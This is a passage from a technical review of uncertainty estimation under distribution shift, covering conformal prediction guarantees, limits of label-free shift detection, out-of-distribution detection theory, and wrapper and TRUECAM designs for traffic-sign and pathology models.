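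Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one group with a tenth of the patients, that group's miss rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better. Raising overall coverage from 95% to 99.5% increases the minimum number of calibration cases from 19 to 199, and it makes the intervals 43% wider if the errors are Gaussian with the same spread for everyone.

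### Guarantees for chosen groups

A developer can guarantee coverage for a limited number of groups chosen in advance, but not for groups that nobody thought of. Vovk's method calibrates each group separately, so the patients with 68% coverage would get their own, wider interval. This requires more labelled data, since 20 groups with 99 calibration cases each need 1,980 cases.

For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest q among the patient's groups. This stops being useful if there are too many possible groups. Suppose a developer wants coverage in every neighbourhood of similar pictures, measured by the distance between pixel values. They prove that the intervals can be no better than the trivial ones if a picture has more than twice as many pixel values as there are labelled pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so 1,500 labelled pictures would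 be too few.

The groups can also be the true classes, in which case separate calibration ensures that at least 95% of real 50 signs get a set containing "50". This guarantee survives label shift because it depends on what 50 signs look like, not on how common they are. For the same reason, coverage calibrated separately for day and night survives a change in the share of night driving, as long as day driving and night driving each stay the same.

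Recent work looks for targets between the average and the individual. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes an approach that replaces groups with functions h of the input and requires

E[h(X) · (1{Y in the set} − (1 − α))] = 0.

If h is 1 at night and 0 by day, this is ordinary coverage at night, but h can also vary smoothly with a patient's age. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) instead controls a norm, a kind of average that can give large failures more weight. One such norm, the root mean square of the miss rates, is 5% if all patients have 95% coverage but 10% for the clinic with 98% and 68% coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) reports better coverage for individual cases under shift on nine datasets, including traffic and epidemic forecasts, though the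 limit that Vovk proved still applies.

### Weighting the calibration cases

When the inputs change, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and its score may tend to have a higher rank. Under covariate shift, where P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) repairs the guarantee by giving each case the weight

w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x).

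The method divides each weight by the total, which includes the new case's weight. It then takes the smallest score q such that the calibration cases with scores up to q carry at least 95% of the total weight. As *JAWS* (2022) describes, the method treats the new case's score as infinite because it is not yet known.

Suppose 10% of drives take place at night under the old conditions and 50% under the new ones. A night drive gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a day drive a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If the 99 calibration drives include 90 by day and 9 at night, their weights add up to 50 + 45 = 95. A new night drive adds 5, so the calibration drives carry exactly 95% of the total weight, and q has to be the largest score of all. If 60% of the new drives were at night, the calibration drives would carry only 94%, and the set would have to include every possible answer. Weighting also reduces the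 available information. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 99 drives in the first case provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Weighting could not help if no calibration drive took place at night.

The guarantee requires the true ratio w(x), but in practice engineers have to estimate it, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes. Estimating it is manageable for day and night but very hard for whole images. The basic method also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the training data. That assumption fails if a model trained on past experiments chooses the next ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) addresses this case with different weights.

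*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows some change in P(y|x) as well, but it uses a sample from the new setting in addition to the weighted old sample. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, derive the standard, weighted and several other methods from one framework. Each method assumes a distribution for the data given partial information about them, and its guarantee depends on that assumption.

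If the change is small, an engineer can accept some loss of coverage. The total variation distance ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ. Suppose 10% of the signs in a new country are unknown to the network and everything else stays the same. No set can contain the right answer for the unknown signs, so coverage falls from 95% to 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, just above the bound of 85%. For a classifier, ρ includes changes in the answers as well as the inputs, so an engineer cannot use unlabelled data alone to show that it is small.

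### Adjusting as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the change by learning from each outcome. After every prediction, the system finds out the true answer and adjusts the miss rate α_t that it will use for the next set:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen successes cancel one miss.

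Adding up the adjustments over T predictions shows that the average miss rate differs from α by |α_(T+1) − α_1|/(γT). α_t can never move more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1, because the set contains every answer when α_t is below 0 and no answer when it is above 1. So the difference is at most about 1/(γT), however the data change. With γ = 0.01, that is about one percentage point after 10,000 predictions.

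The result is strong, but it applies only to the long-run average. After six misses in a row, the system in this example would return every possible answer, which keeps the average on target but is useless as a prediction. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. An electricity forecaster gets it within hours, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis, and a car may never receive the correct label for a sign.

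### Two worlds with the same pictures

Each of these repairs needs new labels or an assumption about what has changed. Unlabelled inputs cannot fully replace the labels or the assumption. For example, two worlds could contain the same pictures of two kinds of sign. A network might read 95% of them correctly in world A but only 5% in world B, where the authorities have swapped the signs' meanings.

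A monitor without labels can use the pictures, the network's features, its confidence or the disagreement among an ensemble. All of these depend only on the pictures and on networks that are the same in both worlds, so the monitor's reading has the same distribution in both. A monitor that raises an alarm for 3% of batches in world A also does so for 3% of batches in world B. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as a mathematical limit that better engineering cannot overcome. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this result for models that rank stocks. If only P(y|x) changes, no combination of per-prediction scores can detect the change better than chance.

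In practice, the inputs and their relation to the answer often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) classifies these combined changes as detectable. But the monitor detects the change in the inputs, which may not indicate how much the relation has changed.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested these limits in *When to Trust a PFN*, using a model for tabular data that learns each new task from examples in its input. Their monitor briefly retrains the model's output stage to stay correct on some labelled familiar cases while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these aims conflict and the error on the familiar cases stays high. An unusually low error therefore indicates a shift.

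The researchers then either changed the class proportions or kept the inputs and permuted the labels. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the change on four of their ten datasets, and its last column gives the loss of accuracy from permuting the labels.

| Dataset | No change | Class shares altered | Labels permuted | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 |
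| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 |

Permuting the labels changed the AUROC by no more than 0.03 on nine of the ten datasets. Covertype was the exception because the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs. The monitor did not detect the changed class proportions in Bank Marketing because customers who accept an offer look much like those who refuse it, so changing their proportions hardly affects the inputs.

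The ranking argument used in conformal prediction also limits false alarms. If the monitor makes 99 test runs on familiar batches and raises an alarm only when a new result is among the lowest 5%, at most 5% of familiar batches will trigger it. This guarantee requires the settings to be fixed in advance, but in their main comparison Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using data known to be shifted.

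Controlling the false-alarm rate also does not prevent alarms about harmless changes. With fixed settings, the monitor stayed silent for only 50% of harmless shifts on average. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence before raising an alarm increased this to 83%, and reduced the detection of harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%. But if a model stays confident as it gets worse, like the one with the noisy camera in the previous section, this requirement would suppress the alarm when it was most needed.

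### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable in principle

OOD inputs differ from familiar ones, which might make them easier to detect than concept shift, but developers have to build the detector without knowing which foreign inputs will arrive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. By OOD they mean inputs from new classes. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the best performance available to its type of model as the data grow. The same algorithm must do so for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

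If any combination of familiar and unknown inputs is allowed, detection is not learnable. One reason is that the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose fog turns 10% of familiar signs and 50% of unknown signs into the same grey disc. Rejecting all grey discs causes fewer mistakes than accepting them only if more than one sixth of the signs are unknown, and familiar training data contain no information about that share. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. AUROC does not depend on the share of unknown inputs, but the best ranking still depends on which unknown inputs appear.

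Detecting foreign inputs can be impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones. Any finite training set leaves gaps. An input in a gap may be foreign, or it may be a familiar kind that happened not to occur in training, and the training data are compatible with both. Fang and colleagues prove this impossibility for models of limited complexity, including ordinary neural networks, if the inputs can take infinitely many values.

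They also find that when the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a condition called compatibility holds. Compatibility means that a single rule is close to the best possible both for the familiar data and for every foreign distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that no detector will work universally, but that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones.

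Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, sharpen both sides of this result. They show that when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap, detection can still be impossible to learn for a model of unlimited complexity, even if the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector then uses a nearest-neighbour rule, accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs. Detection is also learnable if the distributions are sufficiently smooth.

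This helps to explain why distance scores often work on benchmarks whose foreign images look very different from the familiar ones. But filling the gaps can take an enormous amount of data. Dividing each side of a ten-dimensional cube into ten parts gives ten billion cells. The developer also has to know τ, which can't be determined from familiar data. Li and colleagues trained a network on cats but not dogs, and its features for the two overlapped, so no positive τ existed.

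### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may care more about how many predictions are now wrong than about whether the inputs are unfamiliar. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine accuracy on the new inputs only if they also determine the new P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Determining P(y|x) requires an assumption about how the data shifted, and different assumptions give different accuracy estimates.

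Suppose half the signs in the old data are 30s and half are 50s, and a classifier answers "30" for 90% of the 30s and 20% of the 50s. Its accuracy is 85%. In a new town, it answers "30" for 76% of the signs. Under label shift, 80% of the signs must be 30s, so the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88%. Under covariate shift, assuming that only the shares of the two answers have changed, each answer is as reliable as before. An answer of "30" is right 82% of the time and an answer of "50" 89% of the time, so the accuracy is about 84%. The same unlabelled data can therefore lead to an accuracy estimate above or below the original 85%, depending on which shift is assumed.

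Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old validation cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new cases below the same threshold. For example, if the model got 8% of the old cases wrong and 8% of them had a confidence below 0.62, a new batch with 23% of its cases below 0.62 has an estimated error rate of 23%. In tests on images and text, with shifts that included corrupted pictures and new populations, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

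They acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts, and the noisy camera is one of them. If the feature's standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2, the method would estimate an error rate of about 4%, but the true rate would be 31%.

Later methods also depend on assumptions. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) searches for a rival classifier that agrees with the model on old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. If the model's old error rate is 5%, and the rival disagrees with it on 3% of old cases and 15% of new ones, the new error rate is at most 5% + 12% = 17%, apart from a correction for sample size. This bound holds only if the true labels diverge from the model no more than the rival does, which is not the case in world B. The search may also miss the rival that diverges most, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency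 of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the bound then comes out lower but may be false.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from its better method were within 0.1 of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 12%. The method uses the class shares in the training data as its reference, so its estimates could also be misleading if those shares have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research assumes the shift has a single known origin, and it studies cases where the population and data quality change together.

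An operator can often detect a rise in the error rate by labeling a modest number of cases from the new setting. Suppose the operator labels 100 randomly chosen cases and raises an alarm if the model got ten or more wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, there is about a 3% chance of an alarm. If it has risen to 16%, the chance is about 97%, whether the cause is a new population, a dirty lens or a change in what the signs mean.

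## How are the two measures combined in one system?

Labelling a sample of new cases can show that a system has got worse on average, but the system has to decide how to handle each input before anyone has labelled it. It may have measures of how unfamiliar the input is and how likely the prediction is to be wrong. If both measures are exact and the designer can specify how bad each kind of mistake is, decision theory gives the best way to combine them. In practice the measures are rough, and two existing designs, the uncertainty wrapper and TRUECAM, handle this imprecision in different ways.

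### A rule based on costs

Suppose a car can either act on its network's classification of a road sign or hand over to the driver. Acting on a wrong classification carries a penalty of 1, whether the network misclassified a familiar sign or the sign belonged to an unknown class. A handover carries a penalty of 0.1 at a familiar sign and 0 at an unknown one. The car passes one unknown sign for every 50 familiar ones.

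Write p_in(x) for how common the picture x is among familiar signs and p_out(x) for how common it is among unknown ones. Let r(x) be the chance that the network misreads x if the sign is familiar. Apart from a shared factor, the expected costs are

acting: p_in(x) · r(x) + (1/50) · p_out(x),

handing over: 0.1 · p_in(x).

Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the car should hand over when

r(x) + 0.02 · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > 0.1.

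The rule adds the chance of error to a weighted density ratio, so two pictures with the same chance of error can get opposite decisions if their density ratios differ.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreading, if the sign is familiar | 5% | 5% |
| Density ratio | 0.5 | 10 |
| Score | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Decision | Act | Hand over |

Picture B has a one in six chance of showing an unknown sign, and picture A has about a one in a hundred chance.

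In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove that the best possible rule has this form whatever penalties are assigned to mistakes. The constants in their version also depend on the share of foreign inputs and on how often the system may refuse. The rule uses only the chance of error if there is no penalty for accepting a foreign input, and only the density ratio if there is no penalty for errors on familiar inputs.

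Softmax confidence cannot replace the ratio, as a variant of an example by Narasimhan and colleagues shows. Suppose a network is trained on two classes. For one picture, the true probabilities are 45% for each known class and 10% for an unknown class. For another, they are 5% for each known class and 90% for an unknown class. The softmax covers only the known classes, so its correct output is 50% for each of them in both cases. No confidence threshold could therefore accept the first picture and reject the second.

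### Two limits instead of one

A designer could instead set a separate limit for each measure and refuse any input that exceeds either. On a graph of the chance of error against the density ratio, two limits accept the inputs inside a rectangle, while the cost rule accepts those below a sloping line. In the car example, the line runs from a 10% chance of error at a ratio of 0 to a 0% chance of error at a ratio of 5.

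With limits of 10% and 5, the car would act on a picture with a 9% chance of error and a ratio of 4.5, although its score of 0.18 is nearly twice what the cost rule allows. Limits of 5% and 2.5 would prevent all such mistakes, but the car would then hand over control for a picture with a 1% chance of error and a ratio of 4, whose score is only 0.09. How much this matters depends on how many inputs are moderately risky on both measures.

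With separate limits, an operator can see which measure caused a refusal. The cost rule also makes this possible if the system displays both terms of the sum.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, arrive at a similar rule from a different goal. Their system must accept at least a share t of familiar inputs, such as 90%. Within that limit, it minimizes a weighted average of two rates, the error rate on accepted familiar inputs (with weight 1 − α) and the share of foreign inputs it accepts (with weight α). The best score is

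r(x) + (αt/(1 − α)) · p_out(x)/p_in(x).

With t = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9, compared with 0.02 in the car example. The weight is larger because this goal does not depend on how rare foreign inputs are. Franc and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the share of foreign inputs is usually unknown and often changes. But an operator for whom every mistake causes a loss would want the ratio to count for less where foreign inputs are rare, and would have to choose a much smaller α to achieve this.

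### Learning the density ratio

The ratio is hard to obtain because developers rarely have examples of the foreign inputs their system will receive. Franc and colleagues build on 2022 work by Fang and colleagues to prove that no method can learn to approach the best rule from familiar data alone, unless it makes assumptions about the distributions.

Both papers therefore propose using unlabelled recordings from the place of use, which mix familiar and foreign inputs. A second classifier learns to tell the recordings from the training data, and its output gives m(x), which is how many times as common x is in the recordings as in the training data. If a share π of the recordings is foreign, then m(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x), so

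p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (m(x) − (1 − π))/π.

For example, if a kind of picture is three times as common in the recordings as in the training data, and 20% of the recordings are foreign, the ratio is (3 − 0.8)/0.2 = 11. The method also has to estimate π, and it assumes that the familiar part of the recordings has the same distribution as the training data. If the car merely drove more at night than before, the method would treat night pictures as partly foreign, including those the network handles well.

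Franc and colleagues tested the rule on an ImageNet classifier with five collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the combined risk in percent, averaged over all acceptance rates for familiar images, and lower is better. SIRC, an earlier method, multiplies functions of the two scores instead of adding them.

| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
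| Softmax confidence | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Learned density ratio | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| Both, multiplied (SIRC) | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Both, added | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The sum did far better than either part, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the recordings were foreign and came from the same collection as the foreign test images. When Franc and colleagues replaced the learned ratio with ODIN, an existing score that does not use the recordings, the risk on SSB-Hard was 17.40, almost the same as with softmax confidence alone.

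The experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on the ratio, and that a poor estimate of it can be worse than none. With ImageNet as the familiar data and no foreign examples, one version of their rule had a lower risk than softmax confidence on five of eight foreign collections. On photographs of faces, for example, its risk was 0.145, against 0.241 for softmax confidence. Its risk was higher on the other three, including textures, where it was 0.252 against 0.220.

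They also tried learning the ratio from recordings, this time with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The learned ratio worked best on five of seven collections when the later foreign images came from the same source as those in the recordings. When the source changed, the rule often did better with a ready-made score. On photographs of house numbers, for example, the risk was 0.289 with the learned ratio and 0.223 with one such score.

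### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and colleagues developed a design that relies on labelled errors under known conditions. Their uncertainty wrapper surrounds a finished model and estimates from outside how likely each output is to be wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe its parts:

1. A quality model measures conditions that could affect the input, such as rain or a dirty lens. It may use a rain sensor or a separate network that detects rain.
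2. A decision tree sorts inputs by these conditions into groups with similar error rates. It learns the groups from labelled cases that the model got right or wrong.
3. Developers calibrate the tree on new labelled cases that represent the intended conditions of use. This gives each final group, called a leaf, an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. A scope model checks whether the system is within those conditions, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany, and a further model estimates the probability that it is outside them.
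5. The wrapper combines the estimates from the tree and the scope check.

A cautious way to carry out the last step is to count every output outside the scope as wrong. If s is the probability of being outside the scope and q is the bound from the leaf, the chance of a wrong output is at most

s + (1 − s)q.

With s = 10% and q = 3.4%, this is 13.1%. Refusing inputs when this number is too high is equivalent to the cost rule. This policy is the best one if s and q are exact, accepting an unknown sign does as much harm as misreading a known one, and every refusal does the same harm.

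A wrapper raises its uncertainty estimate in fog only as much as fog increased the model's errors on labelled cases, whereas the runway check described earlier rejected nearly all foggy images.

The bound for a leaf depends on how many calibration cases it contains. Suppose there are 200 and the model was right on all of them. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)^200. Setting this to 0.001 gives

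p = 1 − 0.001^(1/200) = 0.034,

so the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%. Bringing it below 1% would take 688 cases without an error. The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 100 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 10%.

A tree's estimates can also jump where it splits. If a tree for detecting pedestrians splits at a distance of 15 metres, its estimate can change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the true risk hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five reduced the jumps, and random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising by Brier score. But the alternatives were harder to interpret and took more computation. In a "fuzzy" tree, for instance, one input can follow several branches at once, so an engineer might have to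 examine 64 leaves of a six-level tree to explain a single estimate.

### Ten pictures of the same sign

A car photographs each sign many times as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the wrapper to use the whole series of images. The study used 1,307 series from a German collection of traffic-sign images. Most series had 30 pictures of one sign.

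The collection has no record of the weather, so the researchers added nine defects by computer: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For calibration and testing, they drew combinations of defects from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations. Most defects stayed the same throughout a series. Calibration and testing each used 392 series, with 28 versions of every series and ten successive images from each version.

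The network misread 7.89% of images when it classified each one alone. A majority vote over the images seen so far lowered the average error to 5.57%. By the tenth image, the vote's error had fallen to 3.69%, partly because the sign looks larger as the car gets closer.

The vote needs its own uncertainty estimate. A simple method multiplies the estimates for the individual images, so two images with 10% each give 1%, and ten give one in ten billion. This product would be the chance that the network misreads every image if the errors were independent, but dirt on the lens affects every image in a series. Suppose that in 5% of approaches the lens is so dirty that the network misreads every image, and that in the rest it misreads 5.3% of images independently. The chance of misreading any one image is still 10%, but the chance of misreading both of two images is 5.3% instead of 1%, and the chance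 of misreading all ten is 5%.

Even if errors were independent, multiplying the error probabilities for each image would underestimate the chance that a majority vote fails, because the vote can fail when only some of the predictions are wrong.

Groß and colleagues compared several ways to estimate the vote's uncertainty. The table's last column shows the part of the Brier score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

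| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest image | Latest image | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product of all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Lowest of all images | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Highest of all images | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Tree that uses the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates produced by far the most overconfidence, yet it had a slightly better Brier score than using the latest image's estimate. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have missed this overconfidence. Taking the highest estimate was safe but so cautious that it could make a system much less useful.

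The tree in the last row also uses four facts about the series: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the images that agree. The share and the total certainty were enough to reach the best score. The tree learns from labelled series how often the vote fails when, say, nine of ten images agree, so it does not have to assume that errors are independent from one image to the next. It gave 65.9% of cases its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, a figure that Groß and colleagues describe as guaranteed with 99.9% confidence.

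That confidence level is harder to justify, because the formula for a leaf treats the calibration cases as independent, yet each series supplied 280 of them. A leaf with 200 cases could come from only 20 approaches. If predictions for the images in an approach tend to be right or wrong together, 20 approaches without an error support a bound of 29%, not 3.4%. Even all 392 calibration series, counted once each and without error, would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. Counting each series once is the strictest method, since different versions of a series do add some information. The estimates were not overconfident on the test signs, which is reassuring, but the same program generated the defects in both the calibration and test sets.

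### The missing scope model

The scope model is the part of the wrapper meant for an open world. Groß and colleagues left it out because all their images were within the intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies the wrapper to networks that identify blood cells and omits the scope model for the same reason.

Their data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements per blood sample, each roughly corresponding to one cell. Small networks recognized lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, and three of their subtypes. The researchers calibrated the wrappers on 33 samples at a confidence level of 99%. Some quality measures, such as how densely a sample's measurements clustered around the one in question, adapted to each new sample. This density measure improved the estimates for lymphocytes. The extra measures did not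 improve the estimates for B cells and T cells, which the networks already classified very accurately.

The wrapper also turns the estimates for single cells into limits on the share of each cell type. Suppose a network labels 10,000 of 65,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1% each, and the other 55,000 as something else, with an uncertainty of 0.5% each. The lower limit is 9,900 lymphocytes and the upper limit is 10,275, or 15.2% to 15.8% of the sample. These limits describe average samples. A badly stained sample could fall outside them because the network would misclassify many of its cells together.

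All the donors were healthy, so the study does not test how the wrapper would handle blood from a leukaemia patient. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that a scope model could use the patient's age and sex, the usual range of the measurements or an OOD score. But the combining formula needs the probability that an input is outside the scope, and an OOD score is not a probability. Converting it into one requires knowing how common foreign inputs are and what they look like. The density ratio is hard to learn for the same reason.

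### TRUECAM

TRUECAM applies two limits in succession, first to the input and then to the prediction. Its task is to tell two types of lung cancer apart, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. In the version that appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained their main network on part of a collection of 941 slides called TCGA, with one slide per patient. For external tests they used CPTAC, a collection of 1,306 slides from 416 patients. Software cuts each slide into tiles, often thousands of them, and the system averages the results. TRUECAM adds three parts to the network:

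- An input gate refuses slides that look foreign, using a network with the distance-aware SNGP design.
- A filter removes ambiguous tiles. The researchers sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their features. Two clusters came mostly from one cancer type each, while the third was mixed and held 66.7% of the tiles. They retrained the network without the mixed cluster, and the system skips such tiles in new slides.
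- Conformal prediction returns a set of possible cancer types. A set that contains both types counts as an abstention.

The filter raised per-patient accuracy by 2.8% on TCGA and 8.1% on CPTAC, while removing the same number of tiles at random lowered it. On two slides that a pathologist examined, the removed tiles showed inflamed normal tissue, connective tissue or dead tissue, none of which helps identify the cancer type.

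In tests on 89 TCGA patients, the full system with 95% coverage reduced errors by 72.0% compared with the original network, from 14 to fewer than 4, with about 15 abstentions. With 99% coverage, it reduced errors by 93.8%. Much of this reduction follows from the chosen coverage. A patient counts as an error only if the prediction set leaves out the true type, so 95% coverage allows errors for about 5% of patients, regardless of how good the network is. Conformal prediction also reached its target coverage with the original network.

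With a better network, the system abstains less often. At 99% coverage and without the tile filter, SNGP gave 7 more TCGA patients a single correct answer than Monte Carlo dropout did, an increase of 23.4%. This implies that about 37 of the 89 patients received such an answer, so the system still referred more than half of them to a pathologist.

A coverage target can be too low for a very accurate network. TITAN, a large network pretrained on pathology slides, was already wrong on fewer than 5% of the CPTAC patients. At a 95% target, conformal prediction kept coverage near the target by returning empty sets, which give no answer, for some patients. A hospital with such a network would need to choose a higher target.

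### What the gate catches and what it costs

To test the gate, Zhang and colleagues mixed lung cancer slides with an equal number of foreign slides, drawn from 218 slides of normal lung tissue taken from near a tumour. Without the gate, coverage was 0.477. The expected value is about 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, because half the slides had no correct answer and the other half had roughly 95% coverage.

A gate that caught 98.0% of the foreign slides raised coverage to 0.931, but it also refused 13.1% of the cancer slides. Out of 100 slides of each kind, about 87 cancer slides and 2 foreign ones would pass, for an expected coverage of 0.95 × 87/89 = 0.93. The foreign slides that pass therefore account for the remaining gap from 0.95.

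The share of lung cancer slides the gate refuses depends on which foreign slides it has to catch. In their 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues used 698 slides of cancers from outside the lung. To catch 99% of those, the gate had to refuse 39% of the lung cancer slides. The two results are not directly comparable because both the foreign slides and the target differ. In each case the researchers knew which slides were foreign when they chose the threshold, and they acknowledge that unexpected inputs in a hospital could get past the gate.

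TRUECAM has a second defence, conformal risk control, which adjusts the prediction sets until coverage reaches 95% on calibration data that include foreign slides. In the example with 87 cancer slides and 2 foreign ones, coverage of the cancer slides would have to rise to 97.2%, which means more abstentions. With this adjustment, coverage stayed close to 95% at all the proportions of foreign slides the researchers tried. In a hospital, coverage would stay close to 95% only if the foreign slides used for calibration resembled the ones that arrive, in kind and number.

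The gate also separates the two risks less cleanly than the design suggests. For the main network, the best gate score was one minus the average softmax confidence of the tiles, which reached an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for a score based on SNGP's uncertainty. With this score, the input gate measures doubt about the prediction. SNGP's uncertainty was the better score for two large pretrained networks, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.967 for confidence on UNI, and 0.993 against 0.854 on CONCH.

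Refusing the CPTAC slides with the worst gate scores made the main network more accurate on the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as controlling distribution shift, but refusing the least confident predictions usually raises accuracy on the rest even when there is no distribution shift.

### Filtering and exchangeability

Conformal prediction requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the gate and the tile filter preserve this property. The gate does so provided that developers fix it in advance and also apply it to the calibration slides. The calibration slides that pass are then exchangeable with new slides that pass, and the guarantee holds for those new slides.

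If new slides go through the gate but calibration slides do not, coverage can rise or fall. Suppose coverage is 97% for the 90% of slides that are typical and 77% for the unusual rest, which averages 95%. A gate that removes all the unusual slides raises coverage to 97% but causes needless abstentions. A gate that mistakenly removes half of the typical slides lowers it to 93%. The published description of TRUECAM does not specify whether the calibration slides passed through the gate. The tile filter is less of a concern if developers finalize it before calibration and apply it to every slide in the same way.

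No gate can make slides from a new hospital exchangeable with those from the old one, because slides that look familiar may still differ in staining or in the patients they come from. The CPTAC results do not test whether the guarantee still holds after such a change, because Zhang and colleagues calibrated conformal prediction on 100 CPTAC patients and tested it on the other 316. The guarantee therefore relied on CPTAC labels, even though the main network was trained on other data. For the large pretrained networks, they also trained the final classifier separately on each collection.

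A hospital that adopted the system in the same way would need to label about 100 patients of its own.

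## Do the measures hold against an attacker?

A hospital can label 100 patients to learn how well a system handles the slides that normally arrive, but this doesn't show how the system would handle slides altered to deceive it. Bad weather degrades a picture in ways that don't depend on the network, whereas an attacker can try many changes and keep one that works. Suppose one in 10,000 small random changes to a picture leaves the input score normal and produces a confident wrong answer. Accidental noise would then cause this failure in one picture out of 10,000, but an attacker who tries 50,000 changes has a 99% chance of finding at least one that causes it. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can also calculate which changes to try.

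Error rates measured on natural data do not apply to attacks. Adding a second monitor may also help less against an attacker than on natural data. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of natural failures would together miss 0.01%, but an attacker can search for inputs that pass both.

### Attacks on the answer and on the confidence

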